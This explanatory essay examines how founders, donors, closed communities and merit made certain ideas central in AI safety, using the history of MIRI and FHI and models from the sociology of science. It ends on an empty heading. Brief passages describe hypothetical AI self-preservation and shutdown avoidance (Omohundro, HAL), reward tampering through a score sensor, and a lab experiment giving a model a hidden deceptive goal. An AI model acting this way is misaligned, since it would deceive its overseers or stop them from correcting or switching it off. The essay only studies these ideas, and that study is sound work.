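# How research communities and funders shape which ideas become central in AI safety

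## What makes an idea central, and how the field began

AI safety is a research field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Many of its founders worried most about future systems more capable than people, and about outcomes as bad as human extinction. In 2014 two small groups did almost all of the work: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put their combined spending that year at $1.75 million. By 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations.

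Much of the field's present vocabulary is at least that old. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, introduced the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources. Both dates come from Timelines Wiki's volunteer-compiled *Timeline of AI safety*. Bostrom called Omohundro's argument "instrumental convergence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini still cited that book in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) when they set out the case that advanced AI is dangerous in its own right.

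Nobody in 2003 or 2008 had a system on which to test such claims. Even in May 2016, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the risks at issue did not apply to the AI systems of the day. But in the same post he explained why Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest philanthropic funder, would make those risks a major priority. So many of the standard questions were in place before the field had many members, much money or any working system of the kind its members feared. How did a handful of people settle on those questions, and why did later arrivals keep some and drop others?

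### The signs of a central idea

An idea is central, or canonical, when a field's members expect newcomers to know it and when researchers, teachers and funders treat it as standard.

The clearest sign that an idea has become central is that writers stop explaining it. MIRI (2013) noted in its strategy for that year that its work on the long-term course of AI received little attention in universities because it rested on assumptions that other researchers might not share. One of its examples was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People at the institute started from this thesis, whereas a visitor from a computer science department would have asked for the argument behind it.

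Teaching materials can also show which ideas are central. The Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss technical work, recommends an introductory series by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the series opens with the worry that people might build agents far more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with human goals. Readers who start with the series encounter this premise before they read about any experiments.

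Calls for grants matter because an applicant can cite the call instead of defending the problem. Hiring works similarly, and job offers and staff biographies provide evidence of it. In 2013, MIRI recommended its visiting fellowships as the best way to learn its mathematical agenda and asked supporters to send it mathematicians with the right background. In the participants' biographies for a 2015 conference, Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the entry for FHI's Stuart Armstrong lists formal decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, before the risks of AI. An idea can show some of these signs and lack others, so centrality is a matter of degree, and it is always relative to a particular group of people.

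An idea can be central without being true. MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, then examined this assumption and concluded that it was completely wrong. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the organisation turned to the safety problem around 2003. Its whole purpose had therefore rested on that assumption for about three years.

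Writing about an idea early does not guarantee influence either. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of human-level AI at some length in a 2004 book. A later MIRI blog post, which Timelines Wiki quotes, judged that he had apparently worked independently of the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition that dominates the topic today". Posner was well known, but later researchers inherited the other tradition.

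Citation counts can overstate or understate how central an idea is to AI safety. Around 2011, an Oxford programme close to FHI took on Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Their estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation became "widely cited (and misunderstood)" (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*), but the topic never became a standard problem in AI safety. MIRI, by contrast, conceded that few people found its introductory papers in journals or books. It still thought the papers were highly useful because thousands of people read them on its website and its staff sent them to dozens of contacts a month. Measuring the institute's influence by citations alone would have missed most of it.

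### People, places and money, 2000 to 2016

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In the years up to 2012, work on AI safety had close ties with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Timelines Wiki lists two technology investors, Peter Thiel and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, as the key funders of AI safety work in this period.

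FHI opened in 2005 with money from the writer and philanthropist James Martin, and was planned to last three years. AI was not its main subject. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director, though he warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. The researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The institute's first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

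The turn to AI came through a book about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future) that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI grew into a research project and eventually into *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011, with Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind among the speakers, and it hired two technical safety researchers over the next two years. Sandberg says the focus changed because the problem turned out to be deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected. That may well be right, but the growth of one author's interest would look the same to colleagues in the same building.

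The field's third early home was LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. It was seeded with posts Yudkowsky had written for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with FHI's involvement. LessWrong members wrote much of the early work on AI safety and decision theory and published it without journal peer review.

In 2013 the Singularity Institute took the name MIRI, handed its training courses and annual public conference to other organisations, and focused on what it called Friendly AI mathematics. MIRI argued that good strategic research was hard to buy because few people had the knowledge to do it, and that it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side. It also said that mathematics attracted academic interest more easily than strategy or philosophy, since a mathematician can take up a clearly stated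 problem without caring whether it matters to society. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on it. Mathematics was also cheap, at about $5,000 a workshop. The first workshop, with four participants, had produced a new probabilistic logic that offered a way round Alfred Tarski's classic theorem on the limits of defining truth.

MIRI believed that Friendly AI was a promising route to safety, and it hoped that the philosophical problems would in time become mathematical ones. But it put mathematics first because of who was available, what they cost and who would listen, not because safety depended most on these problems. The strategy ends with an appeal for money and recruits, so it may stress reasons that would attract them. The shift still had a quick effect. *2013 in Review* reports that MIRI released roughly as much Friendly AI research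 that year as in all earlier years combined. Most of the review uses "what Yudkowsky thinks of as Friendly AI research" as its working definition of such research.

Established AI researchers entered the field in large numbers at a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, ran it with support from Tallinn and from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee that included DeepMind's three founders, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Sessions covered law and jobs as well as the long term. One was about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk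 spoke, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

The San Juan meeting produced a set of research priorities, as the Cambridge research centre CRASSH reported in *The future of artificial intelligence*. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) then announced an open letter signed by leading AI researchers, a $10 million gift from Musk for a research programme, and a grant competition that would open for applications on 22 January, 17 days after the meeting's last session.

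Open Philanthropy helped to pay for that competition. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 6 May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) named advanced AI as a major priority for the year. According to the follow-up post, only a few organisations worked on the risks. Most of them had connections to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and few of their staff had experience in mainstream machine learning.

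Karnofsky also listed technical problems worth working on, most of which concerned systems that learn. In one example, a program learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A far more capable program of the same design, operating outside the game, might maximise its score, and so formally solve the problem its designers had set, by tampering with the sensor that reports the score and preventing anyone from switching it off.

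In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described such difficulties in ordinary machine learning terms. Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. On 24 June Karnofsky added a line to the May post directing readers to the paper. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, writing in 2025, credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda, but that was less clear at the time. In a February 2017 survey, AI Impacts still ranked MIRI's agenda as the largest coherent research project in the field and called for more researchers to carry "Concrete Problems" forward. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, compared with a rough estimate of three or four full-time equivalents working on safety at DeepMind.

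### Large neural networks and governments

The missing systems arrived over the next few years. OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large neural network trained to predict text, in 2020 and released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. MIRI moved to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, but its director Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center around the same time. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that most technical safety work now consists of experiments on existing models.

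Much of this history concerns four research agendas, each a stated set of problems and methods that a group plans to pursue for years. Agent foundations, which MIRI took up in 2013, is mathematical and philosophical work on how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. It is the only one of the four that could get far without a capable model to work on. Learning from human feedback means training a model on people's judgements of its outputs, since people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. Interpretability is the attempt to explain how a model turns inputs into outputs by examining its intermediate computations. Evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous things, and how it behaves in different settings.

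Governments joined in 2023. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute, and Britain held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November. Some of the field's oldest organizations then closed or changed priorities. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024). That same month, MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy change were now its top priority, because it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. It continued to support some research. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards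 and Innovation.

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, took credit in the announcement for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards (Coefficient Giving, 2025). This is a donor's account of its own influence. In 2015, MIRI was already fifteen years old and FHI was ten, though both were tiny.

### What the field includes

Any history of AI safety depends on which work counts as AI safety, and people disagree about that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes research on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, work belongs to the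 extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in engineered systems, estimating their likelihood and reducing them. This last conception would exclude Bostrom's arguments about instrumental convergence and, by the same reasoning, most of agent foundations.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the field's descriptions of itself as evidence that people in it use the narrower conceptions. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, begins with accidents and misuse and then singles out existential risk. They suggest that researchers may sincerely accept the broad definition and still treat bias or privacy as marginal when deciding what counts as AI safety. A few mission statements and introductions cannot show how common this is, but they are the texts newcomers tend to read first.

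Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should adopt the broad definition, for two reasons. First, it explains why philosophical work on power-seeking machines and technical work on detecting abnormal inputs belong together, given that much technical research concerns present systems as much as future ones. Second, a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they would reduce should do better than one that rules some out beforehand.

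The second argument is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the broad community ranks projects by their expected benefit, which guarantees that it does better. A real community has to guess at those benefits. Defenders of the narrow boundary can say that they have already made the comparison and that work on catastrophe ranked first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that, if so, this work would keep its priority under the broad definition too, though they suspect that it would not.

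The same disagreement appears in public policy. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counts discrimination among the harms a safe system must avoid, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough that different groups can cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means.

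Which ideas look central also depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. Decision theory is a standard topic among MIRI, FHI, LessWrong and the groups that grew out of them, but a marginal one if the field includes everyone who studies harm from AI. AI Impacts counted projects that described themselves as AI safety or that insiders had pointed out, and left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. Its description of a field with two institutes and $1.75 million depends on that rule. With a broader rule, it would have counted more people working in 2014 and probably arrived at a different list of standard questions.

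## Four explanations of how ideas became central

Some people say that researchers adopted AI safety's standard ideas on merit, because the ideas described real problems. Others credit the tastes of the field's first members, the choices of its donors, or the closeness of a community whose members all talked to one another. None of these explanations depends on anyone having had bad intentions. They differ on what would have happened if other people had started or funded the field.

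### Merit and usefulness

The simplest explanation is that the early writers saw something real. Matthews (2026), once a skeptic, argues this in *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist, thought of effective altruism as a movement for malaria nets and better treatment of hens, but found that most conversations at one of its conferences were about AI. The resulting article warned that speculating about a technology that did not exist might be a serious mistake. Matthews now thinks the article was plainly wrong. At the time, nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI did not exist. Yet some people at the conference went on to stake their careers on AI mattering enormously. One was Chris Olah, who more or less founded mechanistic interpretability and later co-founded Anthropic.

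Forecasts from the same circle have also held up well. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews put the likely figure at $650–700 billion. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story about what 2026 would look like. Collier (2026) judged it "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

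These successes deserve some credit, though perhaps less than Matthews would like. They are forecasts of how fast AI would advance and how much people would spend on it, and somebody could get both right while working on the wrong research problems. Matthews also now works for Coefficient Giving, so his praise is an insider's. And some effective altruists suspect that early safety advocates helped start the race to build advanced AI, for instance by boosting OpenAI at its founding, in which case the forecasters helped bring about what they predicted.

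The same people were also wrong about some things. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety and decision theory since the early years of LessWrong, thinks they made a clear mistake in neglecting the possibility that nobody could solve the alignment problem in time without a long pause in AI development. This is a serious omission because that possibility bears on whether a research programme was the right response at all.

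There is better evidence that ideas became central because they were useful than because their supporters had foresight. A safety method that improves a product will spread even to companies that never accepted the argument behind it. Learning from human feedback is the clearest case. It was already a very common way to train language models when Vox published *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* in 2023. Vox's reporter sat in on a meeting at Anthropic where researcher Evan Hubinger described a plan to build a version of the company's model with a hidden goal and see whether this kind of training would remove it. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned him not to assume the answer, because training might always remove such deception. Hubinger agreed, but added that a negative result might only mean the team had not tried hard enough to produce the deception.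 The experiment could therefore provide evidence against the worry about deceptive machines without settling it, though no one could have obtained even that evidence in 2008.

If merit is the main cause, competent people with no ties to MIRI or Oxford should identify roughly the same problems once they study the same systems. Ideas that fail should also lose influence, however well connected their supporters are.

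Sceptics replied to Matthews that these fears never belonged only to a small movement. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, so governments and churches might have worried about superintelligent machines anyway once language models became impressive. Companies also had a commercial reason to study the insides of their models, since customers dislike black boxes. The point about film has some merit, because in *2001* the computer HAL turns on the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, which is close to Omohundro's claim about self-protection. But the film lacks the general argument that almost any goal would give a machine this motive, which is the part researchers could work on.

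The reply also weakens the merit explanation less than may have been intended. It takes credit away from particular people, but if the ideas would have emerged anyway, it hardly mattered who founded the field, as anyone who accepts the merit explanation should expect.

A bigger difficulty is that many of the standard questions were in place before anyone could test them. Surviving tests can explain why researchers kept an idea, but not why they first took it up. At that stage they had only arguments to go on, and how convincing they found them depended partly on what they already valued. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on about 60 interviews with people in and around the field. One graduate student in computer science had at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict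 with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind because of population ethics, the philosophy of how much the welfare of future people counts.

### Founders' interests

Newcomers to a field without textbooks learn from whoever is already there. The first members write the reading lists and fill them with the questions that interest them. People who share those interests stay and teach the next arrivals, while others leave without anyone having to exclude them. Dai has called decision theory's central place in AI safety a fluke, on the grounds that it depended on Yudkowsky's interests.

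A simple urn model shows how far this process can go. Suppose two equally good ideas each begin with one supporter. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each joins an idea with probability equal to that idea's current share of supporters. The first newcomer is equally likely to join either idea, which gives one of them a lead of 2 to 1. The second newcomer joins the leader with probability 2/3. The first idea therefore leads 3 to 1 after two newcomers with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The second idea is equally likely to lead 3 to 1, which leaves a probability of 1/3 for a tie.

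Every split remains equally likely however many people arrive. Any particular order of arrivals in which *k* out of *n* newcomers joined the first idea has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. The product of the two is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. In a large field, then, the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Splits of 90 to 10 or more uneven cover a tenth of that range at each end, so they happen one time in five. If a hundred newcomers chose by tossing fair coins instead, such a split would practically never occur.

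Cumulative advantage is the tendency of whatever is already prominent to attract more people, money and citations because it is prominent. Here, the larger idea got its 90 to 10 lead only because it was luckier at the start, but somebody who arrived late would probably conclude that it was much better.

Founders matter so much because the outcome depends heavily on the starting numbers. If one idea begins with three supporters and the other with one, the first ends up with a majority seven times out of eight, although it is no better. If both begin with a hundred supporters, each idea's final share lands between 43% and 57% about 19 times in 20. Chance and personality therefore have most of their effect early. If this explanation is right, the list of central ideas should match the biographies of the first few members, change a lot while the field is tiny and slowly later, and look odd to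 capable people who learned the subject somewhere else.

Real newcomers can sometimes tell a good idea from a popular one. Suppose each supporter of the better idea attracts newcomers 10% more strongly than each supporter of the worse one. The better idea is then certain to take over eventually, but when the field reaches 1,100 members, roughly the number who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, the worse idea is still ahead about one time in three. A slight preference for quality therefore corrects the founders' luck, but far too slowly for a field this size.

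The founders' explanation fits the history of the field itself less well. In the urn model, the proportions can't reverse once they have set, yet AI safety moved from MIRI's mathematics to experiments on existing models, a direction MIRI's founders had not chosen. A defender could say that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" started a second urn next to the first, with machine learning researchers as its founders. That describes what happened reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why newcomers went to the second urn. The likely reasons are that its methods worked or that it had the money.

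### Donors' choices

Donors can make an idea central without changing anybody's mind about it. Suppose two research groups with different agendas start with equal budgets, and one budget grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 10%. After five years, the budgets are about 3.7 and 1.6 times their original size, so the faster-growing group has 70% of the combined funding. After ten years it has 84%. The slower-growing group has cut no jobs, and its budget grew by more than half in the first five years, but a student who counted papers or job advertisements would see one standard agenda and one minor one.

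Differences in growth may reflect differences in quality, but they can also lead a field of honest researchers to a false conclusion, as Holman and Bruner (2017) show in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. In their example, cardiologists in the late 1970s disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard reserved the drugs for high-risk patients and judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks to find out, while survival takes years.

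Drug companies preferred to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They chose Morganroth to chair a conference they convened on how regulators should assess such drugs, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he identified a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took the money. But industry-funded researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and their measure slowly became the default even among people with no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By then the drugs had caused an estimated tens of thousands of deaths, if not hundreds of thousands.

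Money might still have swayed these doctors unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it could not. Twenty simulated researchers compare a drug, which works 45% of the time, with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. In each round they run between 50 and 100 trials of the option they believe is better, then update their beliefs on their own results and those of their contacts. Their methods differ, and some measure success in a way that favours the drug. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of an existing member. Members who run more trials are more likely to be copied, so the process works like the urn, with trials in place of supporters.

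Industry then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. Even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and generous funding made it less likely still. The effect occurs only if researchers start with different methods, because otherwise industry has nothing to select. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a discussion of idealised models, uses the result as a counterexample to the belief that industry corrupts science by corrupting scientists.

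Holman and Bruner also tested a remedy, a public funder with no stake in the outcome. It supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round, and this made the bias worse. A researcher who could run only 60 trials unaided would not qualify, but one who could run 20 more with industry money would reach 80 and receive a public grant as well. In this model, rewarding merit can therefore spread a donor's preference. The public money helped only when the funder didn't count the trials industry had paid for.

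The same mechanism could operate in AI safety, which has had all three things it needs: an initial variety of methods, a system that gives influence to productive people, and a funder that can choose among them. Even without a profit motive, a donor with a sincere hunch about which research is promising would have the same effect as a company with a drug to sell, if that hunch was not a reliable guide. AI safety is in a worse position than cardiology because a trial that measured deaths eventually showed that the heart drugs were harmful, and no such trial exists for a catastrophe that has not happened.

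The best-known critic of this kind is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed after she and her co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, argued that research priorities follow funding, and that a few billionaires had used their money to focus the field on an imagined apocalypse instead of the people AI was already harming. The essay appeared in Wired within weeks of the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest funders. Gebru pointed to grants for recruiting on university campuses, to AI safety courses that effective altruist groups taught at universities such as Stanford, and to a conference workshop that offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum she had not seen in any academic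 discipline.

Effective altruists who discussed the essay online objected that Gebru had inferred too much from a list of investors. People can fund both AI companies and AI safety research without the research serving the companies. That objection seems right, and the prizes and grants show only that donors tried to change what researchers worked on. To show that they succeeded, Gebru would have needed to compare what researchers did with what they would otherwise have done. The essay also combines two claims, that donors turned safety research towards the risk of extinction and that they sped up the building of large models, but evidence for one gives little support to the other. Gebru's strongest point is about campuses, because students who first learn about a subject through one group's course have little to compare it with.

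A Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), extended the charge to government. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that reaching students early was smart because their views "get locked in place". Horizon's director replied that the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates need not hold any particular worldview.

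The think tank RAND, which had accepted more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, answered that it had strict rules against letting any funder influence its analysis. Such rules would stop a donor from changing a researcher's conclusions, but they would not prevent the selection that Holman and Bruner describe, in which no researcher changes their conclusions and some get more staff.

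In 2026 the debate turned to a new set of donors. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which came to $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees are likely to give as well. Some effective altruists are worried because they expect these donors to favour groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued business, such as those that design evaluations for its own safety policy, over groups that want the company to slow down or stop. This could happen without any instruction, because donors who share colleagues and advisers would tend to admire the same organisations. The effective altruists compare this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the staff honest, the institute has lost some of its ability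 to report that a drug does not work.

These critics also made predictions, which is rare in this debate. They expect that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the funding of AI safety charities, and that groups that have called for binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the rest. They say they will have been wrong if, by then, most of the funding comes from outside the industry and safety groups' findings have led to binding limits on Anthropic.

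Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told the news site Semafor that nobody would necessarily want AI companies to regulate themselves, and that state AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. The Next Web summarised his view as being that philanthropy pays for public goods until regulators are ready. This explains why the money might be needed, but it doesn't address the worry about what recipients will feel able to say. Another reply, from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), is that the windfall might never arrive, since the AI bubble could burst or the employees could spend the money on yachts.

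*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. This is the most interesting evidence against simple capture, because a movement that depends on a company's money doesn't usually fall out with it. But many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the split began before most of the money arrived and may still affect who gets any. The timing also means that these donations cannot explain how any current idea became central.

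Many of the standard questions in AI safety are older than any large foundation's interest in them, which is a problem for the donor explanation in general. According to Taillandier and colleagues, when Open Philanthropy became interested, Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. So the field's largest donor took much of its picture of the problem from people who were already working on it. Mainstream funding, if anything, discouraged this work. A computer science professor told the same researchers that if he spent more time on AI safety, he would lose the funding that supported his students. Donors seem to have had much more influence on which early ideas grew than on where those ideas came from.

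### Closed institutions

A group can also settle on the wrong ideas because its members listen to one another too closely. Early AI safety researchers read the same forum, used words that outsiders did not know, and often knew one another personally. Karnofsky, for instance, is married to Anthropic's president and once shared a home with its chief executive. At the meeting Vox attended, the hidden goal Hubinger had chosen for his deceptive model was to say "paperclip" as often as possible, a joke that only people who know Bostrom's thought experiment would understand. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Shared language and trust save a great deal of time, but everyone may hear the same early evidence and draw the same conclusion before anyone has checked it.

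Zollman (2007) formalized this worry in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. In the model, doctors know that an old drug works half the time, but not whether a new one works slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that the new drug is better and prescribes whichever drug currently seems best. After every round, the doctors use their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from to revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Doctors who give up on the new drug stop producing evidence about it, so if they all give up on it when it is better, they will never discover their mistake.

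In Zollman's simulations, the new drug was slightly better, with a success rate of 50.1% against 50%. Among 1,000 patients, that difference amounts to one extra recovery on average, while chance typically moves the total by about 16 either way, so a discouraging batch of results is almost as likely as an encouraging one. Zollman compared groups of three to ten doctors in which everyone heard from everyone with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor heard from only two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner and were wrong more often. In those groups, one unlucky batch could convince all the doctors at once that the new drug was worse, whereas in a ring somebody usually kept prescribing it long enough to produce better evidence.

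Something like this happened with stomach ulcers. Doctors had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused them. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Each doctor who trusted Palmer acted sensibly, but because almost everyone did, research on the bacterial theory nearly stopped until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it about 30 years later. They went on to win a Nobel Prize.

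In Zollman's model, dense communication inside a group causes the harm. Isolation from other groups can help, because it lets an unpopular idea survive until somebody has tested it properly. People who apply the model to AI safety usually make a slightly different complaint, that the field is closed to outsiders. By Zollman's logic, LessWrong's distance from universities may have protected the study of AI risk in the 2000s, when most computer scientists would have dismissed it. The same distance would be a problem later if everyone on the forum had come to agree.

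Stubbornness has a similar effect. Doctors with strong initial opinions keep rival treatments in use for longer, which helps a well-connected group. A group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may disagree indefinitely and never settle on the better treatment. In Zollman's models, groups therefore do best when disagreement lasts for a while and then ends, but this is hard to apply without knowing which stage the field has reached.

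*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) challenges these models by testing how often sparse communication helps. It reran the simulation with success rates for the better option from 50.1% to 70%, batches of up to 6,000 trials and groups of up to 100 people. Sparse communication helped only in a small part of that range, where there were few researchers, the batches were small and the two options were nearly equal. Elsewhere it slowed everyone down for no benefit. This is unsurprising, because telling 50.1% from 50% with any confidence takes about a million trials, while telling 60% from 50% takes about a hundred. When the difference is that easy to detect, it hardly matters who talks to whom.

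AI safety before 2016 met two of the three conditions for Zollman's result, because it had a few dozen researchers at most and almost no data. Nobody knows whether it met the third, that the rival ideas be nearly equal in value. Rosenstock and colleagues regard models like Zollman's as accounts of what might happen in a real community, and they think a result deserves most attention when it survives changes to the model, which Zollman's mostly does not. The closed-institution explanation is therefore plausible for the early field but weaker for the present, now that researchers can run thousands of trials on real AI models in an afternoon. If it still holds, members should agree on ideas before the evidence supports them, and good objections should come from outsiders and take members years to recognize.

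### Where the explanations conflict

These explanations are often compatible because they apply to different stages of an idea's development. Founders could have chosen the first questions, donors could have determined which of them grew, and tests on real systems could have determined which survived. Founders also influenced donors directly, as when Karnofsky relied on Bostrom and MIRI. The donor and merit explanations combine in Holman and Bruner's simulations, where newcomers copy the most productive researchers. This looks like a reward for quality, but funding has already determined who is productive. A closed community would strengthen the founders' influence because its newcomers would encounter few rival reading lists.

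These explanations conflict only in their strong versions. If the standard ideas would have prevailed no matter who started the field, then the founders' tastes made no lasting difference, which contradicts the urn explanation. If grants mostly go to ideas that researchers have already accepted, then donors cannot be the main reason researchers accepted them. The table shows what should happen if each explanation is the main cause.

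| Event | Merit and usefulness | Founders' interests | Donors' choices | Closed institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people with no ties to the field study AI risk | They reach much the same list of problems | They reach a list that reflects their own backgrounds | They work on whatever their own funders support | They raise objections that members had overlooked |
| An idea starts to grow | Good results came first | An early member's enthusiasm came first | A large grant came first | Agreement on the forums came first, ahead of any test |
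| A major donor suddenly stops paying | Researchers find other money for the best work | The founders' circle carries on, paid or not | The work shrinks, whatever its quality | Little changes while the forums and friendships last |
| Experiments go against a central idea | Researchers drop it fairly quickly | It stays on the reading lists | It lasts as long as its grants do | Members discount the result, especially if it comes from outside |

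## How the explanations can be tested

The predictions in the table are hard to check because donors try to fund ideas that already look promising. A promising idea would probably have attracted researchers without the funding, so funding and prominence tend to rise together whichever causes the other.

Comparing funded ideas with unfunded ones can give a misleading picture of what grants achieve. Suppose a field has 100 ideas, of which 20 are promising and will grow from 10 papers a year to 30 with or without a grant, while the other 80 will stay at 10. A donor with good but imperfect judgement funds 16 of the promising ideas and four of the others. The funded ideas then average 26 papers a year and the unfunded ones 11. Anyone who compared the two groups would conclude that grants more than double an idea's output, although they have no effect in this example.

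The error can also make a donor seem less influential than it is. Effective altruists often look for neglected problems, and a donor who picks ideas because they are struggling will seem to have had little effect on them. Even if a grant came before a good result was published, that is weak evidence of influence, since a well-connected donor may have heard about the result months earlier.

The effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Because nobody can observe the latter, some methods only describe what happened in more detail, while others look for a comparison that approximates what would have happened without the grant.

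### Documents, interviews and counts

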